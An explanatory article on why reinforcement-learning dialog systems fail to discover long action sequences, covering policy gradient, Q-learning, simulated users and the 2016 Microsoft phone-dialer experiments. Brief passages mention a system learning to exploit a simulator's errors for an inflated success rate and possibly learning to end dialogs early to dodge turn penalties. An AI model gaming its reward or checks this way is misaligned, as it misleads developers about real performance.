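# Why reinforcement learning can miss long action sequences in dialog systems

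## How does a dialog system learn from reward?

A task-oriented dialog system is a program that converses with a user to complete a task, such as placing a phone call or changing a flight booking. At each turn, the program chooses an action, which can be saying something or calling a piece of software. Programmers originally wrote the rules for these choices by hand. Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. The program holds many practice conversations, each of which receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the program so that conversations with a high reward become more frequent. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trace the idea to a 1997 paper by Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini. Levin and Pieraccini developed it further with Wieland Eckert in *A stochastic model of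 human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), which treats dialog design as an optimization problem.

### A phone call as a series of choices

Williams and Zweig (2016), in *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning*, built a dialog system that places calls from Microsoft's internal employee directory. They wanted to test whether a neural network could learn the task from examples and from reward. In one of the sample conversations they wrote for it, the system asks how it can help, and the user asks for Jason. The system asks whether to use the mobile or the work number, but the user changes their mind and asks for Mike's office phone instead. The system says it is calling Michael Seltzer at work, then issues the software command that places the call. The system takes four actions in total, and the task is complete only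 after the last one.

The usual mathematical description of such a process is a Markov decision process. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists its five parts for a dialog: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after a given action, a reward at each turn, and a discount factor, explained below. A state is the information the system uses to choose an action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to hold everything from the conversation that still matters. If it held only the user's latest word, "mobile", it would lack the name of the person to call. Williams and Zweig used an LSTM, a neural network with a memory that it updates at every turn, to keep such information. The state is then in effect the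 whole dialog so far, written $h_t$ at turn $t$.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid h)$, gives each possible action a probability in each state. In the phone system, the policy is the network, which outputs a probability for each of 14 action templates. These are sentences or commands with blanks for details such as the contact's name. The developer's code then assigns zero probability to any action that is currently impossible, such as placing a call before there is a number to dial, and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one.

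One complete dialog, from greeting to end, is an episode. In the phone system an episode earns a reward of 1 if the system completes the task and 0 otherwise, and nothing along the way. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at turn $t$, counting from zero, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Williams and Zweig set it to 0.95. The four-action dialog above then has a return of $0.95^3$, or about 0.86. If the system had needed six actions to place the same call, the return would have been $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, so discounting favors short dialogs. The discount factor also controls how much later rewards count in training. Kevin Murphy notes in his overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024)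 that a discount factor of 0 makes a system maximize only its immediate reward, in which case asking which number to dial would have no value in the phone system.

Other designers build the preference for brevity into the reward itself. In *BBQ-Networks* (2017), Lipton, Li and colleagues gave a movie-booking system 40 points for success and subtracted 10 for failure and 1 for every turn. Most of the reward functions that Frampton and Lemon surveyed also combined task completion with dialog length, and their designers chose the weights largely by intuition.

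### Policy gradient

One family of training algorithms adjusts the policy directly. After each dialog, the version that Williams and Zweig used changes the network's weights $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \,(R - b) \sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t; w)$$

The term $\nabla_w \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t; w)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of the action that the system took at turn $t$. The sum adds these directions over every action in the dialog. $R$ is the dialog's return, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The baseline, $b$, is an estimate of the average return under the current policy, which Williams and Zweig computed from the last 100 dialogs. The update makes all of a dialog's actions more likely in the situations where they occurred if the dialog went better than average, and less likely if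 it went worse. For example, if the baseline is 0.40, the update multiplies the sum for the four-action dialog by 0.86 − 0.40 = 0.46, and the sum for a dialog that ended without the right call by −0.40.

Every action in the dialog gets the same weight, so a pointless extra question in a successful dialog becomes more likely along with the rest. This error is corrected only over many dialogs, because the pointless question also appears in failures and slower successes, while every success includes the command that places the call. Working out which actions led to the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

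The formula follows from a short calculation, which Murphy's overview sets out in full. The quantity to increase is the expected return, $J(w) = \sum_\tau p_w(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $\tau$ runs over all possible dialogs and $p_w(\tau)$ is the probability of each. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(w) = \sum_\tau p_w(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_w \log p_w(\tau)$$

This is an average over dialogs, so the program can estimate it by holding some dialogs and averaging the results. The probability of a dialog is the product of the system's choice probabilities and the user's reply probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the user's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $w$, which leaves the sum in the update rule. The system can therefore improve without a model of how users behave. Subtracting the baseline does not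 change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one for any weights, so the baseline is multiplied by the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The baseline also reduces the noise in the estimate, and Williams and Zweig note that this makes a dramatic difference to the speed of learning.

Ronald Williams published the basic method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. GRPO, a method for training large language models, descends from it.

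Methods in this family have built-in exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. During training, the program picks each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, so an action with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. The system therefore explores less as the policy puts more of its probability on a single action. After training, it always takes the most probable action.

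### Q-learning

The other family estimates the value of each action and derives the policy from those estimates. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible for the rest of the dialog. If the values are accurate, the best policy is the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in every state.

Q-learning arrives at the values one step at a time. Suppose the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and finds itself in state $s'$. The program can now form a fresher estimate of what the action was worth, $y$, by adding the discounted value of the best action available next to the reward just received:

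$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

The update then moves the old estimate part of the way toward the fresher one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\, Q(s,a) + \eta\, y$$

Here $b$ runs over the actions possible in state $s'$. The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that the update closes. When the dialog ends, there is no next action, so the fresher estimate is the reward alone.

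*Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example with three positions in a row and a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and all estimates start at zero. After the first episode, only the final step has a nonzero value, 1. The step before it gets a value of 0.9 in the second episode, and the step before that gets 0.81 in the third. In the phone system, the command that places the call would gain value first, then the announcement, then the question about the type of phone.

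A table of values is enough for three positions, but a dialog has far too many possible states, so a neural network has to estimate $Q$ instead. Training then reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the fresher one. Mnih and colleagues did this for video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), using a replay buffer to store past experience. Each entry in the buffer records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The program draws entries at random to learn from, because consecutive steps of an episode resemble one another and learning from them in order makes the updates erratic. It can also use each entry many times. Q-learning permits this because its update does not depend on which policy chose the action, so experience from an older policy or another program is just as usable. The policy-gradient update above cannot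 reuse old experience in this way because it is an average over the current policy's dialogs.

In *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to movie booking. They added 100 simulated dialogs to the buffer in every round of training. They kept all the dialogs until the system's success rate matched that of a program with hand-written rules, then emptied the buffer and refilled it with dialogs from the improved policy.

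A greedy policy would keep repeating whatever looked best early on. The default remedy is an epsilon-greedy policy, which picks an action at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the phone system's 14 actions, each of the 13 lower-rated actions has about a 0.7% chance of being chosen at any turn, however far apart the estimates are. In an example from Murphy's overview with two actions and the same $\epsilon$, the lower-rated action has a 5% chance whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. If the program instead samples actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated values, that action's chance is 45% in the first case and almost zero in the second.

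### Simulated users

Learning by either method takes far more dialogs than people are willing to sit through. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, first published in 2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues did improve a working system with human users. The system, NJFun, gave people information about things to do in New Jersey. But Frampton and Lemon explain that such systems learned which action to choose only in certain states and followed hand-written rules in the others, because real users will not tolerate a system that tries every action in every state when most of those actions are unreasonable.

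The usual substitute for a human user is a program that simulates one. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) published a simulator for movie booking in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*. At the start of each dialog, it draws a goal at random from a file that the researchers compiled from labeled conversations. The goal consists of constraints, such as the film, the theater and the number of people, and things the user wants to find out. The dialog system has no access to this goal. The simulator keeps a stack of things still to say, called an agenda, and updates it after each action by the system. When the system signals that it is ready to book, the simulator checks the tickets against the goal. The dialog succeeds if the system books the right tickets and answers every question within a maximum number of turns, and otherwise fails.

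The simulated user for the phone system is a smaller program that works on the same principle. It picks a name and a type of phone at random, including some that the system does not cover. It usually answers questions, but it can also ignore them, volunteer information or give up. About ten probabilities determine which it does.

Practice with a simulator is useful only to the extent that the simulator behaves like people. Li and colleagues warned that a system could learn to exploit the errors of a machine-learned simulator and so show a misleadingly high success rate. This risk matters more now that large language models play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who played the user on 165 customer-service tasks. An automatic check of the final database determined whether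 each task succeeded. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely pushed back when the system made a mistake. This created an "easy mode" in which the same system succeeded more often than it did with people. A success rate with simulated users is therefore better evidence of which training method works than of how well a system would perform in service.

### Imitation and reward

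A dialog system can also learn by imitation. Here an expert supplies example dialogs, and training raises the probability of the expert's action $a^*_t$ at every turn:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi(a^*_t \mid h_t; w)$$

This is the policy-gradient rule with the expert's actions instead of the system's and without the factor $(R - b)$. Williams and Zweig could train one network both ways by changing only how they calculated the gradient. Imitation requires the correct action at every turn, while learning from reward requires only a judgment of the whole dialog, which doesn't show what the system should have done instead. Mistakes are also easier to fix with imitation, because the designer can write another example. With reward learning, the designer has to change the reward, and Williams and Zweig caution that the effects on the policy can be hard to predict.

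Examples are expensive, however, and even a large collection can leave out situations that the system will meet. Kwan and colleagues add that a system trained to reproduce the next action does not account for that action's later consequences. Designers turned to reward because it requires no labeled correct action and a system that tries actions for itself can find strategies that nobody demonstrated. Developers have since applied the same reasoning to language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on hard questions with a reliable automatic check. The model began to verify its own work during training, without large-scale human annotation. For tasks with no such check, its developers used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

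## What happened in the runs that failed?

Williams and Zweig trained the phone system ten times from reward alone. The runs differed only in their random numbers, which determined the network's starting weights, the simulated user's requests and the actions the system tried. In some runs, the system did not find certain sequences of actions in 10,000 practice dialogs, so it could not complete the tasks that depended on those sequences.

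### The experiment

The network was small, with 32 hidden units and about 19,000 adjustable weights. At each turn it received 112 numbers. These encoded, among other things, the kinds of information the user had just given, how many people in the directory matched the name, how many types of phone that person had, which actions were possible and what the system had done last. The network chose among 14 action templates. The developer's code ruled out an action only if a blank in it had no value yet. "How can I help you?" has no blanks, so the system could ask it at any turn, even in the middle of a call that was going well.

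Williams and Zweig also wrote 21 example dialogs by hand. These averaged 7 turns, counting both the user's and the system's, and the longest had 11. They did ten training runs from each of five starting points: random weights, or a network that had first learned to imitate 1, 2, 5 or 10 of the examples. Each of the 50 runs then trained with the policy gradient for up to 10,000 dialogs. To measure progress, they froze the policy and ran 500 more dialogs with the simulated user. The task completion rate is the share of these in which the system completed the task.

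Their training method differed from the textbook update in three ways. First, they added a small constant to every probability before an update, because the mask gives some actions a probability of exactly zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Second, they used AdaDelta, a method that smooths successive updates, because it made learning much faster. Third, after every update, the program checked whether the network still reproduced its example dialogs and, if it did not, repeated the imitation training until it did. Imitation could therefore correct the policy at any point in the 10,000 dialogs of a run with ten examples, while a run with no examples had only the reward to learn from.

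### Low averages and a wide spread

Williams and Zweig plot the average and standard deviation of the completion rate over the ten runs, with a separate line for each number of examples. The standard deviation measures how far apart the runs were. With no examples, the average was low and the standard deviation was large. With a few examples, the average rose faster and the runs ended up closer together.

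Williams and Zweig give no figures for the individual lines, but the vertical axes end at 80% for the average completion rate and at 30 percentage points for the standard deviation. The 80% limit suggests that even the best starting point left at least a fifth of the dialogs incomplete. Some of those failures probably had nothing to do with learning, because the simulated user sometimes asked for people or phone types the system did not cover, and sometimes gave up.

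The paper attributes the low line to reinforcement learning alone, which "sometimes fails to discover a complete policy". It adds that some runs with few examples, not only those that started from nothing, failed to discover certain action sequences. It does not report how many runs failed, and the number can't be worked out from the curves. Suppose eight runs reach 60% and two stay at zero. The average is then 48% and the standard deviation 24 points. Five runs at 72% and five at 24% give the same two figures, even though all ten complete some calls. The phrase "complete policy" suggests that the failing runs had learned part of the task, but this is only an inference from the wording.

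A large spread in completion rates must reflect differences between the learned policies, because chance moves a rate measured over 500 test dialogs by only about 2 percentage points. The network was large enough for the task. In a separate test, the same kind of network, an LSTM with 32 units, learned by imitation to reproduce all 21 example dialogs. A network without memory could not do this, because some turns that called for different actions looked identical without the earlier conversation. The LSTM could therefore represent every branch in the examples, including any that the failing runs lacked.

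It is less certain that those runs never produced the missing sequences. Williams and Zweig say that the runs failed to discover them, but they publish no training logs. A run could have produced a sequence once or twice and then lost it as later updates made it less likely. The final policy would look the same in either case, but the remedy would differ. A system that never produces the sequence has to explore better, while one that produces it and then loses it has to make better use of its rare successes. The experiment also stopped at 10,000 dialogs, so it does not show whether the failing runs would have recovered with more training.

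Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often training fails. If one run in ten fails at some setting, ten runs will include no failures about 35% of the time. A follow-up in 2017 used 100 runs. The spread among runs with one or two examples is also harder to interpret than the spread among runs with none, because each run drew its examples at random from the 21. One run may have started with an example of a difficult call and another with an easy one.

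The failure rate also depends on the simulated user's hand-set probabilities. These determine, for instance, how often a user asks for a phone type that does not exist, and so how often the system practices its response. Different probabilities could have made the failures more or less common without any change to the learning method. Williams and Zweig also tested each policy with the same simulated user it had practiced on. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) had already cited research in which policies trained with an overly simple simulated user did well with that user and very poorly with more realistic ones.

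### Which sequences were missing?

Williams and Zweig do not name the sequences that the failing runs missed, but their example dialogs show which calls need the most actions. The table lists the successful calls from those examples. An apology and the offer that follows it count as one action.

| Situation | What the system has to do | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives a full name and an available phone type | greet, announce the call, dial | 3 |
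| The user gives a full name but no phone type | greet, ask for the type, announce, dial | 4 |
| The requested type does not exist, but two others do | greet, offer the two, announce, dial | 4 |
| Several people share the name | greet, ask for the full name, save the phone type, announce, dial | 5 |
| Nobody has the name | greet, ask again, save the phone type, announce, dial | 5 |
| The requested type does not exist, but one other does | greet, offer the other, save the phone type, announce, dial | 5 |

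In the last row's dialog, the user asks for Frank on his cellphone. The directory has only a work number for Frank Seide, so the system apologizes and asks whether to call that number. The user says yes. The system then has to issue a command that saves "work" as the phone type, announce that it is calling Frank Seide at work, and issue another command to dial. The whole sequence has a return of $0.95^4$, or about 0.81. If the user declines the work number, the example ends with an apology and a goodbye.

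The step that saves the phone type is easy to miss because the user hears nothing when it happens and it earns no reward of its own. But the developer's code keeps each piece of information until a new value replaces it, so before this step the system presumably still has "cellphone" on record, which Frank does not have. The announcement and the dialing command need a valid number, and the mask probably blocks both until the system saves the new type.

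The failing runs plausibly missed branches like this one, which has as many actions as any successful call in the table and arises only when the user asks for a missing phone type and then accepts the alternative. Longer cases are possible. A user who asks for "Michael on his cellphone" might first have to give a full name and then learn that this Michael has only a work phone, which would take six actions. But the failing runs could also have missed something simpler, such as asking for the phone type when the user had not mentioned one. A count of failures by type of request would have shown which cases they missed.

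In this experiment, a "long" sequence meant roughly five or six correct choices in a row, and even the longest was short by the standards of later systems.

### The troubleshooting system of 2007

Williams and Zweig wrote that earlier applications of reinforcement learning to dialog had the same difficulty with long action sequences and delayed rewards. Their only citation for this is Williams, *Applying POMDPs to Dialog Systems in the Troubleshooting Domain* (2007). That paper describes a telephone system that helps a customer repair a broken internet connection. The optimization succeeded in its experiments, and the paper does not report a failed learning run.

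The title refers to partially observable Markov decision processes, which extend the previous section's framework to cases where the system cannot observe the state directly. The troubleshooting system could not observe whether the customer's modem was on, and speech recognition got 30% of their answers wrong. The system therefore kept a probability for each possible condition of the equipment and updated these probabilities after every answer and network test.

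Williams built two versions. The smaller one had five actions and two possible faults. A standard planning algorithm found policies that fixed between 98.9% and 100% of the simulated connections, in dialogs that averaged 5.1 to 6.5 turns. The larger version drew on about 100 real support calls and had 18 actions and seven possible causes of failure. The system earned 100 points for correctly identifying the causes and fixing those it could, and lost 100 for ending the call with a cause unidentified or unresolved. It lost 1 point for every other action, so most of the reward came at the end.

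To optimize the larger version, Williams started from a 19-state controller, written by hand to follow the support agents' usual procedure. The algorithm "rewired" this controller to earn more reward. In 500 simulated dialogs, the optimized system completed 96.1% of tasks in an average of 19.9 turns. The original controller completed 78.0% and took 76.5 turns. Even with perfect speech recognition, the original completed only 88.6%, mostly because it ran past the 100-turn limit.

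These dialogs were several times longer than the 2016 phone calls, and their main reward was just as delayed. But the hand-written controller already contained a working sequence, so the optimizer did not have to find one by accident. The optimizer also had a full model of how customers and equipment behave, so it could calculate the consequences of an action without trying it. The smaller version had the model but no hand-written controller. The paper is therefore better evidence for what happens when a designer removes the need to find a working sequence by trial and error.

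Williams warned that these decision processes are "notoriously difficult to optimize" and said that other researchers had simplified their troubleshooting problems to make the calculation feasible. The citation may refer to this remark, but needing too much computation is a different problem from never encountering a success during learning. In the 2010 review, Williams mentions the troubleshooting system only as an example of how to add a network's condition to the state.

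### Earlier signs of the difficulty

*Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (2008), also by Williams, is a closer precedent. It describes a voice dialer for 50,000 employees of the telephone company AT&T. The program generated practice dialogs by choosing actions at random, used them to estimate how dialogs unfold, and calculated a policy from the estimates. In the unrestricted version, every action was available at every turn, so the system could transfer a call without confirming the name, or ask for a city when only one person matched. In the restricted version, hand-written rules limited the choice. For example, the system had to begin by asking for a name and could transfer a call only after trying to confirm that name.

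Williams varied the number of practice dialogs from 10 to 10,000, running the whole procedure ten times for each version at each number and testing every policy on 1,000 dialogs. The unrestricted version needed many more practice dialogs to reach the same completion rate, and its ten policies differed more in the reward they earned. Williams attributed bad policies in early experiments to a lack of data, because many combinations of situation and action had occurred too rarely for their estimates to be right.

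Learning in the 2008 experiment was slow and, as in 2016, unreliable across otherwise identical runs. But with enough dialogs, both versions of the dialer reached roughly the same completion rate, so the experiment showed no lasting failure. The practice dialogs always used random actions, so additional dialogs kept adding evidence about every available action. The reward was also more informative than the 1 or 0 used in 2016. The dialer lost 1 point for each action, gained 20 for a correct transfer and lost 20 for an incorrect one, so even an unsuccessful dialog could show which mistakes to avoid. The 2010 review by Williams, which also cites work by a second group, reports more generally that hand-written limits on the available actions made optimization faster and more reliable than exhaustive exploration.

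*Combining Reinforcement Learning with Information-State Update Rules* (Heeman, 2007) gives stronger evidence that a system can settle on an inferior policy. The system had to find a short list of flights for a simulated user. It could ask for the origin, destination, airline, departure time and number of stops, ask whether the user was flexible on any of these, query a database and display the results. In the paper's sample dialog, the system takes ten actions. It asks for three details, queries the database, asks for the airline, queries again, asks whether the departure time is flexible, queries a third time, displays three flights and ends the conversation.

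The training algorithm minimized penalties instead of maximizing rewards, and it explored with an epsilon-greedy policy with $\epsilon = 0.15$. Each question added a penalty of 1 point, database queries and long lists of flights added more, and failing to give the user appropriate information added 90. Heeman trained 30 policies with no restrictions on the system's actions and 30 with each of three increasingly strict sets of rules. The mildest set excluded senseless moves, such as asking for something the user had already said. The next set also required the system to end the conversation after displaying flights for the first time. The strictest added parts of a sensible strategy, such as asking for the origin, destination and departure time first.

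| Rules on the system's actions | Practice dialogs until the average cost fell below 17 | Average cost at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370,000 | 16.65 |
| No senseless moves | 100,000 | 16.95 |
| Also display flights only once, then finish | 4,000 | 15.24 |
| Also parts of a sensible strategy | 1,000 | 15.68 |

A complete handwritten strategy scored 17.17, where lower is better. The unrestricted system eventually beat it, but only after far more training than Williams and Zweig gave their phone system.

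The unrestricted policies had an average final cost of 16.65, while those trained with the second set of rules averaged 15.24. The rules only removed options, so any policy possible under them was also possible without them, and the best unrestricted policy must have a cost at least as low as the best restricted one. Heeman had continued training until the average cost stopped improving, so the search had missed better policies that were available. Heeman wrote that the search strategy was probably inadequate for such a large space, and warned that a larger space raises the chance of getting caught in a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere.

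Heeman also observed that policies "did not always converge", meaning that they did not always settle with further training, and left the reason for later work. The paper gives only averages over the 30 policies, so it is unclear whether a few were very bad or most were slightly worse than they could have been. Heeman, Fryer and colleagues returned to the question in *Using reinforcement learning for dialogue management Policies* (2012). To study when and how training converges, they used a task in which only the policy varied and the user's behavior did not.

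## Why does trial and error miss a long action sequence?

Suppose exactly one sequence of $H$ actions completes a task, and an untrained system picks the right action with probability $q$ at each turn. The probabilities multiply, so a dialog succeeds with probability $q^H$. If the phone system chose among its 14 actions with equal probability, a call that needs five right actions would succeed about once in $14^5$, or 537,824, dialogs. A run of 10,000 dialogs would have about a 2% chance of containing even one success. If the mask left four possible actions at each turn, the call would succeed about once in $4^5$, or 1,024, dialogs, and the same run would contain about ten successes on average.

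Real dialogs often allow some wrong actions. Asking "How can I help you?" in the middle of a call wastes a turn but doesn't necessarily ruin the call. If every wrong action only wastes a turn and the user stays for ten turns, the system needs five right choices out of ten instead of five in a row. Several sequences may also succeed, since a system that has to ask five questions can usually ask them in any of 120 orders. Users can also make some questions unnecessary by volunteering details, as the simulated user that Williams and Zweig wrote sometimes did.

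Success is rarer if the same simulated user ignores a question or gives up. It is also rarer if a request is uncommon, because most practice dialogs then offer no chance to learn how to handle it. The table shows how much these assumptions matter for a task with five right actions. In the last row, one caller in 20 makes the request.

| Situation | Chance of success per dialog | Average successes in 10,000 dialogs | Chance of no success at all |
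|---|---|---|---|
| 14 possible actions, no mistakes allowed | 1 in 537,824 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 14 possible actions, mistakes only waste one of ten turns | 1 in 2,900 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 4 possible actions, no mistakes allowed | 1 in 1,024 | 9.8 | 0.006% |
| 4 possible actions, no mistakes allowed, rare request | 1 in 20,480 | 0.5 | 61% |

Under the last row's assumptions, only some runs would find the sequence. A three-action call with four possible actions at each step would succeed on average once in 64 attempts, so every run would find the right sequence quickly.

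Movie booking is harder because the system has 39 actions. *Adversarial Advantage Actor-Critic Model for Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses 280 labeled conversations that average 11 turns. If that figure counts both speakers, the system takes five or six of those turns. A system choosing at random would take five specific actions in a fixed order about once in 90 million dialogs, and in any order about once in 750,000. Lipton and colleagues report that a Q-learning system that explored at random did not succeed once in thousands of dialogs.

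These odds apply if the policy stays as it was at the start. Training could improve them if the system learned something useful from its failures.

### Policy gradient without a success

When only one sequence earns a reward, the sum over all possible dialogs in the policy-gradient formula has a single nonzero term. If the user's replies are the same every time, the expected gradient is

$$\nabla J(w) = \gamma^{H-1} q^H \sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi(a^*_t \mid h_t; w)$$

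where $a^*_t$ is the right action at turn $t$. The sum is the same as in the imitation rule. On average, then, learning from reward moves the weights in the direction that an example of the successful dialog would, but multiplies the step by $\gamma^{H-1} q^H$. For five actions, 14 equally likely choices and a discount factor of 0.95, the step is about 660,000 times smaller.

The program learns from individual dialogs rather than from this average, and almost all of them fail. A failed dialog has a return of 0. If the previous 100 dialogs also failed, the baseline is 0, so the factor $(R - b)$ is zero and the weights do not change. A run that begins with 5,000 failures therefore still has its initial policy. AdaDelta, which Williams and Zweig used to speed up learning, cannot help here because it rescales the gradient, and rescaling a zero gradient leaves it at zero.

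In the phone system, easier calls soon succeed and raise the baseline above zero. Each failed attempt at a rare call then makes all of its actions less likely, including any correct ones. But if every attempt at that call fails, they all have the same negative weight, and the changes cancel on average because a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. These changes add noise to the policy without providing any information about the missing sequence.

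More practice dialogs per update would reduce the noise, but the gradient would still be tiny. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this for a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each. The only reward is at the far end, and reaching it requires the same correct action in every state. The theorem assumes that the policy gives every action some probability, but gives the correct one less than 1/4 everywhere. The exact gradient is then at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, even though the policy is far from optimal. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so using the curvature of the objective to escape flat regions is of little help.

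The theorem's condition on $H$ covers the gradient only for chains of about 560 steps or more, so a direct calculation is more useful for a five-action call. Suppose the system has a separate set of probabilities for each turn, starts with 14 equally likely actions and follows the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1. It would need about 150,000 updates to learn the sequence, even though each update would average over every possible dialog. *MADE* (2021) uses exact gradients on the same chain because they remove the problem of finding the reward and leave only the slowness of the optimization.

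*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* also has a more favorable result for policies stored as a table with an adjustable score for each action in each state. Exact gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy if the learning rate is small enough and episodes can start in any state. Some episodes then begin one step from the reward, where success is easy. A dialog system normally starts every episode with the greeting, so it does not meet the condition on starting states.

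### Q-learning without a success

Q-learning updates its estimates after every action, including the actions in failed dialogs. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this makes no difference before the first success. If all estimates start at zero, the fresher estimate after any action is

$$y = 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 = 0$$

and the update replaces zero with zero. Every action looks equally good, the program breaks the tie at random, and the chance of success stays at $q^H$.

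Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) give a short proof of this in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. In their example, the system moves left or right along a row of $S$ states, and an episode is just long enough to reach the far end. The system earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses right at every step and no move fails. Until the first success, every estimated value is zero, so an epsilon-greedy policy chooses at random, as does a policy that samples actions according to their estimated values. The first success takes at least $2^{S-1} - 1$ episodes on average, or more than a million for 21 states.

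A neural network starts with small random estimates instead of zeros, but training on failures pulls them toward the value of failure. *Efficient Exploration for Dialog Policy Learning with Deep BBQ Networks* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) describes a movie-booking task in which success earned 50 points and failure 0. Without successful dialogs in the replay buffer, the network settled on a value of 0 for every action in every state. These predictions were accurate for the dialogs it had seen, so the training error did not push them away from 0.

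Small remaining differences between estimates can make exploration worse than random choice. An epsilon-greedy policy mostly repeats the action with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is highest only by accident. Suppose there are 14 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the action with the highest estimate is wrong at all five turns. The policy then produces the right sequence about once in 54 billion dialogs, compared with once in 537,824 for random choice. The action with the highest estimate changes during training, so these odds would not hold throughout in a real system, but a low $\epsilon$ is a poor choice before the first success.

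### Confidence in the common case

A system that has learned to handle some calls may become less likely to discover how to handle others. In the five-action call to Frank, who has no cellphone number, the system has to offer the work number and save the phone type. It learns to greet, announce and dial from ordinary calls, but it never has to make an offer or save the phone type in those calls because the requested phone type is available.

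Suppose the mask leaves four equally likely actions at every turn, so the Frank call starts with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. Practice on ordinary calls raises the probability of each of the three familiar actions to 0.9. If the offer and the saving step stay at 1/4 each, the probability of the whole sequence rises to $0.9^3 / 16$, or about 1 in 22. But the network uses the same weights for all calls, so practice on ordinary calls can also make actions that those calls don't need less likely. If the two unfamiliar actions fall to 0.01 each, the probability of the whole sequence drops to about 1 in 13,700. Learning the ordinary calls can therefore make the Frank call much easier or much harder to learn, depending on how the network generalizes.

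Once an action has become unlikely, policy gradient training is slow to make it likely again. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that when the policy is a table of action scores, the gradient for one action in one state is proportional to the product of three quantities: how often the system reaches the state, how likely it is to take the action there, and how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. If the other two quantities are equal, an action with a probability of 0.01 gets a gradient 25 times smaller than one with a probability of 0.25. The system also tries the unlikely action less often, so training has fewer chances to detect that the action is useful. The trained policy can therefore handle common calls reliably but almost never try the actions a rare call needs.

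Williams and Zweig observed failures that fit this explanation, since some runs missed only certain sequences. But they do not report how the probabilities of individual actions changed during training, so the runs could also have missed a rare sequence because it was improbable from the beginning.

### Ending the dialog early

A penalty for every turn can teach a system to give up. In the movie-booking system of 2017, success earned 40 points, failure cost 10, and each turn cost 1. Suppose that one of the actions ends the dialog at once. A system that continues for $c$ more turns pays $c$ points and has some probability $p$ of turning a loss of 10 into a gain of 40. Without discounting, continuing is worthwhile only if

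$$50p > c$$

If the booking needs ten more turns, continuing is worthwhile only if the system succeeds more than 20% of the time. An untrained system succeeds far less often. Short failures do lose fewer points than long ones, so a policy learned from the system's experience stops visiting the later parts of the dialog, where the booking takes place. A larger reward lowers the threshold. Williams used 100 points for success and minus 100 for failure in the troubleshooting system, so 20 more turns would be worthwhile there at a success probability above 10%.

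Training may be stuck at a policy like this, rather than just slow to improve it. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives an example of a chain of states on which policy-gradient training can have an inferior local optimum when the starting states do not cover the problem well. More updates of the same kind do not help at that optimum.

Results from Lipton and colleagues hint indirectly that a system may learn to hang up, though the paper does not describe one that did. Their standard Q-network, which started with 100 example dialogs in its replay buffer, succeeded in 26.9% of test dialogs and averaged 0.87 points. The rewards for success and failure alone would have given it about 3.5 points. If the reported reward is the plain sum of the points, turn penalties took away only about 2.6 points per dialog, so an average dialog lasted roughly three turns. The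 best system in the same test succeeded in 50.3% of dialogs and lost about 4.4 points to the penalty. The weaker system's failures were therefore probably short. It may have learned to end dialogs early to limit the penalty, or it may have tried to book before it knew what the user wanted.

This cannot explain the phone system's failures. Discounting favored quick successes, but a failed call earned 0 whether it ended after two turns or ten.

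A penalty for each action can also help exploration. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* proves that such a penalty, or a different choice of starting values, makes searching for a goal tractable for Q-learning, whereas earlier analyses had found exponential difficulty. If value estimates start at zero and the system loses a point for every action, an action's estimate falls when the system tries it. The system then favors untried actions because their estimates are higher. This depends on keeping a separate estimate for each action in each state. A neural network may also lower its estimates for similar actions that the system has never tried, which removes the incentive to try them.

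### Finding a success and learning from it

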